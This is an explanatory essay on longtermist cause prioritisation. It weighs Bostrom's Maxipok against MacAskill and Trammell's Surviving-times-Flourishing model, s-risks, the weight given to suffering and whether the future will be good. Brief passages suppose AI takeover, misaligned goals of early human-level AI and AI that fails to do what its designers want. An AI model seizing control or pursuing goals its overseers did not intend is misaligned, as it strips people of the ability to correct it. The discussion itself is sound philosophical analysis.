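A defender of convergence could suggest that societies will fail to converge only if moral realism is false, meaning that there are no objective moral truths. In that case, it may matter much less how anyone uses the resources of the cosmos. MacAskill and Assadi answer that societies could fail to converge even if moral realism is true, because people might learn the moral truth and not care, or deliberately avoid learning it. They also address bounded value by trying five ways of putting moral theories on a common scale. A reasonably low ceiling on value doesn't make the best futures better under any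 of the five.

They concede one exception, extremity of the best, which is the view that the best uses of resources are thousands of times better than ordinary ones. One way to compare theories is to pick a small difference, such as whether you stubbed your toe today, and count it equally on every theory. If extremity of the best is true, the best futures are worth far more stubbed toes than they otherwise would be. A second method, which gives every theory the same variance (a measure of how widely values are spread), has the same result. If either method is right, extremity of the best could dominate the expected value even for someone who thinks it is probably false.

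MacAskill and Assadi reply that nobody should be confident in either method, and that both seem to lead to fanaticism. If a view on which the best use of resources is 1,000 times better than ordinary uses outweighs a more probable view on which it is only ten times better, then a view on which it is 100,000 times better should outweigh both, unless we think it is at least a hundred times less likely than the 1,000-times view. We know too little to be sure of that. The same reasoning applies to a view on which the best use is ten billion times better, and so on. The expected value of the best use then exceeds any finite number, and every decision depends on the most extreme hypotheses. A defender of Maxipok who relies on the exception thus faces the same problem with small chances that Bostrom left unresolved. MacAskill and Assadi add that different groups might divide up the future's resources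 and use them differently, which would produce intermediate values even if extremity of the best is true.

The averaging argument gives an undecided person good reason not to ignore quality. Suppose some action would make surviving futures 4% better if Dichotomy is false and no better if it is true. Someone who gives each possibility a 50% chance should then expect a 2% improvement, assuming the stakes are equal, which is roughly as valuable as cutting the risk of extinction by two percentage points. But the argument shows only that intermediate futures are possible, not that anyone alive today can choose between them. If surviving futures could have any value from 0 to 100, but no present choice predictably affected which value they had, survival would still be the priority.

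### Maxipok as a heuristic

Many people who follow Maxipok never believed anything as strong as Dichotomy. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum (collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*), Cotton-Barratt objects to the phrase "if Maxipok is false" in Forethought's summary. He says Maxipok is a heuristic, which can't be true or false and will sometimes give the wrong answer. He would judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics people might have adopted. By this standard, a single invented case in which Maxipok goes wrong, such as the world government that prevents extinction but makes the future 5% worse, is weak evidence against it. Critics would have to show that such cases are common, or that another rule does better.

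Cotton-Barratt objects less to the full paper, which makes clear that it is replacing Bostrom's principle with a more precise one. But he isn't sure he would have accepted the precise version even when he was generally persuaded by Maxipok. It requires a form of Dichotomy that he finds implausible, and he guesses that Bostrom wouldn't have supported it either. The precise version is also a claim about which actions exist, and before giving up a useful rule, he would want practical guidance on how to find better actions as well as proof that there are some. In his view, MacAskill and Assadi suggest alternatives but don't directly argue that pursuing them would be better in expectation than following Maxipok.

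Cotton-Barratt proposes a weaker Dichotomy that he finds much more intuitive. It covers anything that could become locked in, with predictable long-term effects on the value of civilisation, and that would take us away from the best outcomes. He suggests that most of these lock-ins would leave us with worlds less than 10% as good as the worlds without any lock-in. Those lock-ins would be existential catastrophes in their own right, so people who follow Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

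If the weaker Dichotomy is true, much of the disagreement about priorities disappears. Quality matters enormously, but most of the ways to lose it permanently are drastic enough that Maxipok already covers them. Cotton-Barratt presents the 10% figure only as an intuition, though. Some of the possible lock-ins that MacAskill and Assadi list could be drastic, such as the goals of the first AI systems with human-level abilities. Others could be a matter of degree, such as the share of space that each value system controls. Even if only one lock-in in ten is a matter of degree, it might be the easiest to influence.

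### Keeping the option to improve

Defenders of Maxipok as a heuristic can also point to practical advantages that don't depend on how value is distributed. The most important is that survival leaves open the chance of reform. Suppose a civilisation would realise 40% of its possible value if nothing changed, but later generations have an even chance of reforming it and raising that to 90%. Its expected value is then 65%. Even a late reform would secure most of the value, and later generations should know more than we do about what is good, so it makes sense to leave them problems that can wait.

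Bostrom argues that humanity should aim for a path that leads to technological maturity without a dismal and permanent flaw, even if parts of that path are less stable than standing still. He compares us to a rocket in mid-air. The rocket was stable on the launch pad and will be stable again in space, but for now it is burning fuel that will soon run out. Simply trying to stay safe for as long as possible would be like hovering to save fuel, which would keep the rocket up a little longer before it crashed. The crew should instead burn enough to escape the Earth's gravity.

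The option to improve is valuable only if later generations can use it and want to. A regime that controls what its citizens may think or discuss could last forever with no real chance of reform. Option value is therefore a reason to prevent extinction and also early lock-in, even of arrangements that seem pleasant. It supports leaving partial shortfalls for later only if they can still be fixed then.

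Extinction also rules out learning by trial and error. People usually deal with a new danger by watching what happens, limiting the damage and changing the rules to prevent a repeat. Bostrom points out that this can't work for an existential catastrophe, because nobody gets a second attempt. A bad constitution or a cruel farming system leaves people who can study the mistake, unless it has become permanent.

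### Agreement between moral views and between rivals

Another practical advantage is that people with very different moral views can support preventing extinction. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom cites, sees humanity's future as a vast shared project of science, art, particular cultural traditions and hopes for a more just society, and thinks we owe it some loyalty. An existential catastrophe would end that project or drastically limit it. It would also frustrate many people's strong preferences and break a chain of inheritance that we may have a duty to continue. Many religious views would condemn it as the destruction of God's work. These views differ on how much priority preventing extinction should have, and some philosophers give it little. James Lenman, for example, has argued that it largely doesn't matter when humanity dies out, as long as it isn't too soon.

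Bostrom's arithmetic relies mostly on a more disputed reason for preventing extinction, the loss of people who would otherwise have existed. Beckstead discusses person-affecting views, on which creating someone doesn't benefit them, so the absence of future generations harms nobody. Someone who holds such a view can still oppose extinction for the sake of people alive today, but doesn't count the 10¹⁶ future lives.

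Beckstead argues that the quality of future lives is less controversial. He uses another of Parfit's cases, in which a community can either conserve its resources or use them up. If it uses them up, people live slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. The choice also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people in the worse centuries would never have existed if the community had conserved. As long as their lives are worth living, the choice arguably harms none of them. Yet almost everyone thinks the community should have conserved, including many people who hold person-affecting views and find the case hard to explain. Broad moral agreement is therefore a good argument for preventing a catastrophe that would kill everyone now alive, but a weaker argument for ranking the survival of future generations above the quality of their lives.

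Rival countries can also agree to avoid extinction without agreeing on what the future should be like. The United States, China and Russia might all accept limits on technologies that could kill everyone, since extinction would harm them all. They would find it much harder to agree on which values or forms of government should become permanent, and any of them might see an attempt to settle the question as a bid for power.

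However, rivals who all want to survive could disagree about how to reduce the risk of extinction. One reader of Forethought's summary commented that we don't know whether the best way to reduce the risk from AI is to stop or slow its development, or to continue and hope to solve alignment before someone malicious builds a dangerous system. Rivals would still find it easier to cooperate against extinction than against everything Maxipok covers, because they might not agree on which permanent regimes are dismal.

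## The case for giving quality comparable priority

The astronomical number of possible future lives multiplies the value of small improvements in quality just as it multiplies the value of small cuts in extinction risk. Beckstead raised this as an objection to putting survival first. We therefore can't use the size of the future to decide whether to work on quality or survival. The choice depends on how much each can be improved and how many resources that would take.

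### Surviving times Flourishing

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with the economist Philip Trammell, makes the comparison with a simple model that multiplies Surviving (S) by Flourishing (F). With probability S we get through this century and can expect a future worth F. With probability 1 − S we don't, and get about nothing. So

expected value of the future ≈ S × F

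If S is 80% and F is 10%, the future is worth 8% of the best feasible one in expectation.

A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile, meaning that you see only a 1 in 10,000 chance of things going better. "Roughly zero" means within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where a best feasible future scores 100%. The model excludes value before 2100 because almost all the value at stake comes later. It also holds fixed the chance of surviving later centuries, on the assumption that nobody today can change it. That chance multiplies the value of every option equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

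MacAskill and Trammell admit that their boundary between the two factors is awkward. Some AI takeovers and coups count as failures to survive, while others only lower F. They considered dividing futures by whether humans are in control, but found that line too blurry. This matters most when F is very low. If survivors can expect only 1% of the possible value, an AI takeover that produced 0.5% would count as survival, with half the value of the average surviving future and five times the cut-off.

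### Comparing the two shortfalls

Suppose we could make survival certain and leave F alone. Expected value would rise from SF to F, a gain of (1 − S)F. If instead we could make every surviving future as good as the best feasible one, expected value would rise from SF to S, a gain of S(1 − F). The ratio of the second gain to the first is

S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F)

This ratio is greater than 1 whenever S is greater than F, because the SF terms cancel. Quality is therefore the bigger problem for anyone who thinks our chance of surviving is higher than the share of possible value we can expect if we survive. The table gives the figures for four pairs of estimates that either MacAskill alone or MacAskill and Trammell together consider reasonable.

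| S | F | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect quality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

On the second row, raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain. The ratio climbs steeply down the table because it equals the odds of survival divided by the odds for F. With survival at 80% and F at 10%, those odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 9, and 4 divided by 1/9 is 36.

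MacAskill and Trammell lean towards the higher ratios, and put the scale of the quality problem at around 100 times that of survival. In *Better Futures*, the collected edition of the essays, MacAskill (2025) adds that the expected ratio might be larger than your median estimate if you give extreme cases some weight. But averaging ratios can mislead. Someone evenly split between the second and fourth rows would get an average ratio of about 4,900. If they average the gains first, they get 85% from perfect quality and about 1% from certain survival, a ratio of about 85. Someone choosing what to work on should use the average gains, because their choice affects the gains.

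### Why priority depends on cost

Nobody can completely solve either problem, but people can raise S or F slightly. How the two compare depends on what we count as an equal increase. The next table starts from S = 80% and F = 10%, which gives an expected value of 8%.

| Equal step | Expected value after raising S | Expected value after raising F | Ratio of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One percentage point | 8.1% | 8.8% | 8 |
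| 1% of the remaining shortfall | 8.02% | 8.72% | 36 |
| 1% of the current level | 8.08% | 8.08% | 1 |

All three rows are correct. F has a shortfall of 90 points and S has a shortfall of 20, so closing 1% of the shortfall raises F by 0.9 points but S by only 0.2. The figure of 36 includes this advantage for F. The advantage disappears if we compare proportional increases instead, because a 1% increase in either factor raises S × F by 1%.

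MacAskill and Trammell prefer to measure steps by the remaining shortfall. They follow Cotton-Barratt's version of a common method for choosing problems, which multiplies a problem's scale by its neglectedness and its tractability (how much of the problem extra work would solve). The method is sound as long as the units match. If scale is the value of closing the whole shortfall, tractability has to be the share of the shortfall that a given effort closes. Multiplying the 36 by an estimate of how many percentage points a project would gain would count F's larger shortfall twice.

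The model implies that the next pound should go to whichever factor it raises by the larger proportion. With S at 80% and F at 10%, raising S by one percentage point is as good as raising F by an eighth of a point, to 10.125%. Work on quality can therefore cost up to eight times as much per point and still be as good a use of money. If it costs twenty times as much, survival should come first despite the ratio of 36.

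Because F is further from its ceiling than S, progress on quality could continue for much longer. S can grow by at most a quarter from 80%, while F could in principle grow tenfold. But this advantage doesn't matter to someone whose project will only change either factor a little.

MacAskill and Trammell also argue that working only on survival is very unlikely to be best, because the action with the highest product of S and F is rarely the one with the highest S. This is true but doesn't show much, since the best action overall could still be among the very best for survival, which is all that the precise version of Maxipok requires. A more useful consequence of multiplying the two factors is that raising one makes raising the other more valuable. When F is 10%, an extra percentage point of S adds 0.1% of the best feasible value. If people raised F to 50%, it would add 0.5%.

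### How likely survival is

MacAskill puts our chance of surviving this century above 80% but doesn't argue for this in the essays, citing instead a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, Metaculus forecasting questions, and a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues that included superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). Forethought's summary on the EA Forum gives the chance of extinction this century as about 4% according to Metaculus and 1% according to the superforecasters. Ord's estimate for all existential catastrophes is 16%.

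Subtracting either extinction figure from 100% doesn't give S, because S also excludes worthless futures in which somebody survives. Both figures also predate most of the recent progress in AI, since Ord published his in 2020 and the superforecasters gave theirs in 2022.

Several people who commented on Forethought's summary thought these figures far too optimistic. Seth Herd, who works full-time on AI alignment, argued that nobody who studies the problem in detail can defend a risk below 10%, and that people become more pessimistic the longer they think about it. A commenter called Arepo replied that this may be a selection effect, because people who find the arguments convincing go into the field, while those who are unconvinced have little reason to publicise their views.

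Will Aldred, who has worked full-time in forecasting, distrusts superforecasters on this subject for a different reason. They build their records on questions that resolve quickly, where predicting that little will change often earns a good score. He quoted an example from the forecaster Nuño Sempere. If a disaster has a 2% chance each year, it will take 50 years on average to arrive. Until it does, forecasters who put the chance near zero will have better records than those who correctly said 2%.

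Another commenter, Ben West, pointed out that MacAskill's argument requires only that S be closer to its ceiling than F is, not that survival be nearly certain. MacAskill confirmed that he meant this. The argument therefore holds even if estimates of survival are very pessimistic, but only if F is low. The table shows how many times larger the quality problem is at different levels of existential risk.

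| Existential risk this century | F = 10% | F = 50% | F = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 80% | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

If F is 10%, survival becomes the larger problem only when the risk passes 90%. But someone who thinks we have an even chance of aligning advanced AI, and that success would almost guarantee a near-best future, should put F at about 90%. For them, survival is nine times as big a problem as quality. They disagree with MacAskill mainly about F, which he and the philosopher Fin Moorhouse think is low because near-best futures are a narrow target that future people are unlikely to aim at.

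### Which world gets saved

The model so far treats S and F as independent, which implies that a world just rescued from catastrophe is as promising as any other. Trammell (2018) had already questioned this in *Which World Gets Saved*, using two hypotheses about human psychology. The first is that violence will keep declining until humanity is permanently at peace. The second is that some anger and impulsiveness will always remain and will keep causing mass torture and world wars.

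An asteroid is as likely to hit a peaceful world as a violent one, so people who deflect it save an average future. Nuclear war is much more likely in a violent world, so people who prevent one have probably saved a violent future. If that future would be worse than no future at all, the risk of nuclear war offers some protection against it. Someone who believed this might support asteroid deflection and oppose the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear risks. Even if both futures would be good, preventing one of these catastrophes could be worth much more than preventing the other.

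MacAskill and Trammell put invented numbers on the idea. The world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In the well-run world F is 19% and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run world F is 1% and the risk is 38%. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%. Now suppose you learn that a catastrophe would have happened if you hadn't prevented it. Of every 20 such catastrophes, 19 happen in the badly run world, so there is a 95% chance that you live there. The expected value of F in the world you saved is

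95% × 1% + 5% × 19% = 1.9%

Preventing the catastrophe was therefore only about a fifth as valuable as it seemed. The drop is slightly larger if we define F strictly as expected value given survival, because the well-run world survives more often, so F starts at 12% rather than 10%.

They see no strong reason to apply a similar discount to work on quality. Even if that work succeeded only in the badly run world, it would lose less than a quarter of its value, because the chance of survival there is 62% rather than 80%.

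The size of the discount depends on how strongly danger and bad prospects go together, and the example assumes a very strong link. If the risks were 25% in the badly run world and 15% in the well-run one, F in the saved world would be about 7.8%, a modest reduction from 10%. Danger may also sometimes go with better prospects, as in a case MacAskill and Trammell describe. We don't know how much capability an ideal program could get out of a given amount of computing. If it could get a great deal, AI will probably advance faster and be more dangerous, but the same computers could also eventually produce more value. They think the link between danger and bad prospects is stronger, but call the matter debatable.

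A commenter called Larks gave another case in the discussion of Forethought's summary. Competition between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous, but it has also been one of the main causes of human progress. A world under a single power might therefore be more likely to survive but less likely to flourish. MacAskill agreed about the past but doubted that the past was a good guide to the future. Liberal societies have done well partly because they were good at science and economic growth, and he expects this advantage to disappear once technology is mature. He also said he was torn between centralised and decentralised futures.

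West objected that his estimate of the risk depends on things like how hard alignment is, which seem to have little to do with how good a surviving society would be. MacAskill replied that West should also take into account that his own action made the difference. If alignment were impossible, the action would have failed, and in a well-run world, other people would probably have reduced the risk already. MacAskill concluded that a decisive action is therefore evidence that the world is "pretty messed up".

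This reply works better for familiar dangers than for new ones. A society that still hasn't secured its nuclear weapons after eighty years is probably bad at solving problems, but even a sensible society might fail to notice a danger that appeared last year. A reader of Trammell's post argued that if someone nearly starts a nuclear war, we may learn about their situation or how people behave now, but very little about how people will behave in the long run. Another reader pointed out that many catastrophes would be accidents. Trammell accepted that much of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's work prevents accidents, so it might not differ much from asteroid deflection.

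The argument is also a reason to prefer some ways of reducing risk to others. One reader suggested getting people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings. Trammell liked the idea partly because it would reduce the risk of war only if it first made people kinder, so the worlds it saved would tend to be good.

The value of preventing extinction also depends on what would happen without us. MacAskill and Trammell think another species on Earth would more likely than not develop civilisation if humans alone died out. They also think there is about an even chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe. If others would have used half of our resources about as well as we would, our survival adds only half as much value as it seems to. Using those resources exceptionally well would still add most of its value, because others would be unlikely to do the same. One commenter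 on Forethought's summary estimated that other civilisations would recover at least 84% of the resources, which would cut the scale of extinction risk accordingly, but didn't expect this to change the conclusions much. All these estimates are little better than guesses.

### Actions that change both factors

Few real actions change only S or only F. *Beyond Existential Risk* counts the two effects separately, as an action's existential impact and its trajectory impact. In the paper's example, a strong world government removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes the future 5% less valuable, so it does more harm than good. It would be worth founding only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%. If other dangers had already reduced the chance of survival to 80%, the government would have to raise that chance to more than 84%, because a 5% loss of quality cancels out a relative increase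 of about 5% in the chance of survival.

How we divide an action's benefit between survival and quality changes the size of each part but not the total. Suppose a reform raises S from 0.5 to 1 and F from 0.1 to 0.2, for a total gain of 0.15. In the paper's formula, the extra survival is multiplied by the old level of quality, so survival accounts for 0.05 of the gain and quality for 0.10. We could equally well multiply the extra survival by the new level of quality, and the extra quality by the old chance of survival. Survival would then account for 0.10 and quality for 0.05. When an action changes both factors a lot, it therefore makes little sense to argue about whether it is really work on survival or work on quality.

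Preparing for global disasters may be an action of this kind. In a comment on Forethought's summary, David Denkenberger said he thinks the main long-term benefit of preparation is to quality rather than survival, because countries that knew how to feed everyone after a nuclear war would be more likely to cooperate and less likely to slide into totalitarianism. MacAskill agreed that a nuclear war could do great long-term harm even if humanity survived, because it would destroy many of the leading democracies, but he wanted the argument for preparation spelled out further.

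The model also leaves out the chance of surviving beyond this century. A commenter, JackM, objected that getting through one century isn't enough, because we need a lasting reduction in risk, which he called existential security, and may be a long way from achieving it. MacAskill replied that a high risk in later centuries lowers the value of S and F equally, so it doesn't change how they compare. He is right about the comparison, but later survival could itself be the best thing to work on. MacAskill thought such work would look more like improving quality, for example by making human decisions wiser. Arepo disagreed, suggesting that settling other planets would protect us more reliably than wisdom, since a disaster would then have to reach every settlement.

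### The size of MacAskill's claim

MacAskill argues only that work on Flourishing is "in the same ballpark of priority" as work on Surviving, which is a much weaker claim than his ratios might suggest, and he isn't confident that it ranks higher. He thinks the quality problem is larger and more neglected, but he expects it to be harder to make progress on and regards this as the strongest argument against his view. He also leaves some reasons for preventing catastrophe out of the comparison. People don't want to die or lose everyone they love, and they may owe more to those alive today than to future generations. He accepts that such obligations generally favour survival.

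Commenters disagreed about whether improving the future's quality or preventing extinction more reliably does good. JackM argued that survival is good only if the future it leads to is good, which it may not be if it contains enormous numbers of suffering animals or digital minds. Improving quality would help whether or not the future would otherwise be good. West replied that projects that reliably improve quality are hard to find. For example, giving digital beings legal rights might protect them from harm, but they would soon vastly outnumber humans, who would in effect lose power to them. Preventing extinction often seems to him one of the most reliable things anyone can do.

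MacAskill agreed with JackM's main point and acknowledged West's. He doubted that wild animals would matter much to the total, since digital beings could live in far more places. In our solar system alone, he expects there could be more than a billion digital beings for every wild animal. Whether survival is good would then depend mostly on how those digital beings fare. This question does not arise in the S × F model because F is positive by assumption. If F were negative, increasing the chance of survival would lower the expected value of the future.

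## The case that avoiding bad futures comes first

Some people think the average future in which humanity survives may have zero or negative value. One reason is that suffering may matter more than happiness, or that creating happy people may do little or no good. Another is that a huge civilisation may harm so many animals and artificial minds that the harm outweighs the benefits to its citizens. Anyone who accepts one of these claims has less reason to prevent extinction for the sake of the long-term future, and more reason to prevent the worst futures.

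An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Anthis (2022) counts s-risks as quality risks. He defines quality risks more broadly than the 2016 definition, including any risk to the value of future individuals' lives, even the risk that a tenth of the future population will have barely good lives instead of very good ones.

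An s-risk need not make the whole future worse than nothing. A civilisation with a million happy planets and ten hellish ones would contain astronomical suffering, but whether it was good on balance would depend on how much weight the suffering deserves.

### How much weight suffering gets

An example with invented numbers shows how the weight matters. If humanity survives, there is a 60% chance of a future worth +1, a 20% chance of one worth 0 and a 20% chance of one worth −1. Survival then has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.2, or +0.4. If bad outcomes count w times as much as good ones, the expected value is

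0.6 − 0.2w

This is zero when w = 3 and negative when w is higher. The table assumes that extinction is worth 0 and that the chance of survival is 80%. It compares raising that chance by one percentage point with changing one in every hundred surviving futures from −1 to 0.

| Weight on bads (w) | Expected value if humanity survives | Gain from one more point of survival | Gain from one point fewer of bad futures |
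|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | +0.004 | +0.008 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | +0.024 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.002 | +0.032 |
| 10 | −1.4 | −0.014 | +0.08 |

In this example, preventing bad futures does twice as much good per point as preventing extinction, even when suffering gets no extra weight. Survival leads to the average mix of futures, which is worth only 0.4, while averting a bad future gains a full unit. When w is 3, survival has an expected value of zero. Above 3, preventing extinction does harm, leaving aside the people extinction would kill.

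The sign flips at 3 because good futures are three times as likely as bad ones. *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states the general rule by comparing a person's "E-ratio", the ratio of good to bad they expect in the future, with their "N-ratio", the weight they give to bad relative to good. The further the E-ratio exceeds the N-ratio, the stronger the case for preventing extinction over reducing s-risks or improving the future in other ways, and the reverse holds when the N-ratio is larger. Two people can therefore disagree about how much priority preventing extinction deserves because they expect different futures, weigh suffering differently, or both.

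According to the post, calling suffering "four times as important" as happiness also means little until we specify which amounts we are comparing. Anthis thinks there is no natural unit, so he sets a unit of good equal to a unit of bad by definition. But he notes that when people imagine the most intense pleasure and pain, and ask how many days of one they would trade for a day of the other, the pain tends to seem larger. Some philosophers go further and hold that preventing suffering takes priority over creating any amount of happiness. On that view, no finite w is high enough, and even a small chance of a terrible future outweighs the good ones.

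Caution about risk can also give bad futures extra weight. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) assumes that pleasure and pain count equally and that only humans matter. In his model, the best future has ten billion people living wonderful lives for a billion years, which is 10¹⁹ good years. The worst future has as many people living in misery for as long, and is worth −10¹⁹. He gives the best future a 1 in 100,000 chance, the worst a 1 in 10 million chance, and a middling future most of the remaining probability. A donation that cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 then adds about a billion wonderful years in expectation.

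But Pettigrew denies that we have to maximise expected value. Most people think it is permissible to take 30 units of something good for certain over a 50% chance of 100, even if each unit is worth as much as the last. Decision theories that allow this give extra weight to the worst outcomes. For example, someone might square the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome. The best future then gets a weight of 1 in 10 billion. Squaring the 0.9999999 chance of avoiding the worst future gives about 0.9999998, so the worst future gets a weight of about 1 in 5 million. The worst future then counts 2,000 times as much as the best, although it is a hundred times less likely, and under these weights preventing extinction makes things worse.

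Pettigrew suggests that morality might require us to use our own attitude to risk, or the combined attitude of the people our choice affects, who are mostly cautious. He expects many readers to take the conclusion as a sign that the theory of value behind it is flawed, but is agnostic himself.

### If making happy people does no good

Many people think it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but agony, but don't think anyone is obliged to create a happy child. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. On the strict version of this view, adding a miserable life makes the world worse, but adding a happy one doesn't make it better. The good futures in the example then count for 0 instead of +1, and the expected value of survival falls from +0.4 to −0.2.

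This figure leaves out everyone alive today, and person-affecting views still give us a reason to prevent extinction for their sake. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimates how strong that reason is and finds that the answer depends heavily on how far extra work would reduce the risk. He argues that someone ten times more pessimistic than he is about this disagrees with him mostly about the facts rather than about population ethics.

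A commenter in *Discussion Thread*, part of a 2025 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, sees no value in making sure that future beings exist for their own sake. But the commenter prioritizes the welfare of the beings who would exist if humanity survives, because there could be astronomically many of them. On this view, improving the quality of the future takes priority over preventing extinction, even if the future will probably be good.

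A permanent tyranny is bad on many views that are neutral about whether future people exist. We can think it doesn't matter whether there are people in the year 3000 and still want any who do exist to be free and happy. Many people also care about justice and liberty for their own sake, and a tyranny violates these however large its population. But not every person-affecting view gives us a reason to prevent a distant tyranny, and the difference depends on how the view compares lives:

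- On a wide view, it is worse if the people who exist have worse lives than other people would have had in their place. Preventing a tyranny in the year 3000 is then valuable.
- On a narrow view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for some particular person. As in Parfit's case of the community that uses up its resources, nearly everyone born under the tyranny would never have existed without it, so it harms none of them if their lives are worth living.

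Someone with a narrow view should therefore discount a distant tyranny about as heavily as a distant extinction. If their view includes the asymmetry, the exception is a tyranny so cruel that its subjects would be better off never having existed, because creating such lives is still bad. So s-risks matter on a much wider range of person-affecting views than merely disappointing futures do.

Someone who sees no value in creating happy people can still have reasons to want humanity to continue. As Fanciullo explains, the philosopher Johann Frick thinks that humanity is valuable for its own sake, as great works of art, cultures and wonders of nature are, and that valuing it properly includes wanting it to survive. That is a reason to prevent extinction, but it doesn't obviously get stronger as the number of future people increases, so it may be weaker than the reason to prevent astronomical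 suffering.

### Animals and artificial minds

The other main reason for pessimism is how humans already treat beings that can't defend themselves, and it doesn't require an unusual theory of value. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen reports the worry that our terrible treatment of animals suggests we would also mistreat artificial minds, if we develop them and see them mainly as tools.

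Anthis sorts beings by whether they are moral patients, whose lives can go well or badly, and whether they are agents, who can protect their own interests. If most future patients are also agents, they can leave bad situations, bargain and resist; otherwise, how well their lives go depends on how much the powerful care about them. Anthis expects that many future minds may be small, strange and politically powerless, perhaps because others created them and have always controlled them. They would have nothing to offer in a bargain, so cooperation among the powerful might not protect them.

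Anthis doubts that better technology will remove every motive for harm, even though it may end the farming of animals. A spacefaring society might use sentient beings as workers or experimental subjects, or make them suffer for entertainment, revenge or religious reasons. Groups might also threaten to torture beings that their rivals care about. He adds that suffering may be simpler than happiness, and so easier to produce, because one thing going wrong may be enough to spoil a life that needs many things to go right.

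On the other side, violence, disease and poverty have declined, and people generally want good things more than bad ones. Anthis accepts this but points out that most of the progress has helped humans, so it is weaker evidence about how farmed animals or digital minds will fare. He scored the arguments on both sides, then combined his own and other people's scores in several ways. About 30% of the totals were highly negative, 40% weakly negative and 30% weakly positive, with almost none highly positive. These percentages describe how the result varied with the scores and the method of combining them, and are not probabilities of each kind of future. Anthis warns readers not to trust the numbers much.

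He thinks preventing extinction should be the priority only if the expected value of survival is highly positive, because that work competes with other promising projects. His argument therefore doesn't require the future to be bad overall. He also thinks that when estimates are this speculative, we should sometimes treat a value close to zero as zero.

Anthis favors moral circle expansion, which he defined in 2016 as doing more to accommodate the interests of all sentient individuals, not just those who are most like us or have the most power. In a 2018 essay, he argued that this should take priority over reducing extinction risk through AI alignment. An AI system that faithfully carried out human wishes would give other beings' interests only as much weight as humans do, which may not be enough to make the future good.

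Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has argued that spreading values is often more important than preventing extinction. According to a commenter on Jacy Anthis's post, one of his reasons is that nearly everyone has an incentive to prevent extinction, while few people share his values. One more advocate for powerless beings could therefore make a larger difference than one more person working to prevent extinction. In a passage Anthis quotes, Tomasik says our values will very likely be lost to chance or competition, but he sees some chance that a world government, or several separate powers in space, will find ways to preserve their goals indefinitely. Spreading values matters most if that happens, although critics object that spreading one's values is uncooperative.

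Lukas Gloor, who also gives priority to preventing suffering, has looked for ways to avoid the worst outcomes from AI without reaching the best ones. A commenter on Jacy's post described Gloor's paper on "fail-safe" AI and suggested that this work might be easier than solving the whole control problem, because more outcomes would count as success. A system that fails to do what its designers want could still fail in a way that creates very little suffering.

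### Reasons to expect a good future

Paul Christiano's *Why might the future be good?* (2013) challenges the idea that competition will select for selfishness. Anyone who wants to influence the future has a reason to survive and gather resources now, whatever they value. A person who wants to fill the universe with happy people will therefore expand as hard as one who wants to fill it with copies of himself. In the past, people have passed on their values unreliably, because children and new employees bring values of their own. If each generation could choose the values of the next, as it might with machine intelligences, influence would gradually pass to those who care most about the distant future.

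Christiano thinks people's long-term preferences are much closer to their stated moral beliefs than their short-term preferences are. By his own standards, he expects a future based on humanity's long-term values to be perhaps ten times worse than one based on his, but probably not a thousand times. He suspects altruists would produce most of the value even if they controlled only 1% of the resources, because selfish people have little reason to create large, happy populations. When a commenter objected that values might change badly during the transition to machine intelligence, Christiano agreed that he hadn't addressed this. He put the chance of handling it well at more than 50% but less than 90%.

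But people who care about the distant future can still have bad values. In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) models groups whose share of the population changes according to how fast their values spread. In one run, 1% of people start with values like Christiano's, 0.2% are fanatics with their own long-term vision, and the rest care mainly about the near term. Values like Christiano's spread 50% faster than those of the near-term majority, and the fanatics' values spread 20% faster still. The first group grows to just over 20% of the population, then shrinks as the fanatics take over.

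Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage forever, but he argues that we can't say which group will spread its values faster in the long run. Fanatics do well in frightening times and are more willing to seize power, while more careful people may be better at cooperating and at achieving their goals. He concludes that we have no principled way to assign a precise probability to the future being good. *Axiological Cluelessness*, a 2025 preprint, argues that a strong form of this ignorance would make reducing existential risk less cost-effective than some global health charities.

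Another reply is that lives worse than nothing should be rare if future minds can leave bad situations or switch themselves off. Many people in terrible circumstances also say they would rather live than die, which might mean their lives contain more value than an observer sees. But the argument covers only beings that understand their situation and control their own existence. A hen in a cage can't choose to leave, and a digital mind might have an owner who could stop it from deleting itself or restore it from a copy. People also stay alive out of fear or for their families.

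Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, defend reducing extinction risk on the assumption that an extra happy life makes the world better and an extra miserable one makes it worse. They think nearly all the value or disvalue at stake lies in futures where humans or their successors settle space, because those futures would contain far more beings. Anthis criticizes the essay for omitting many of the arguments for pessimism.

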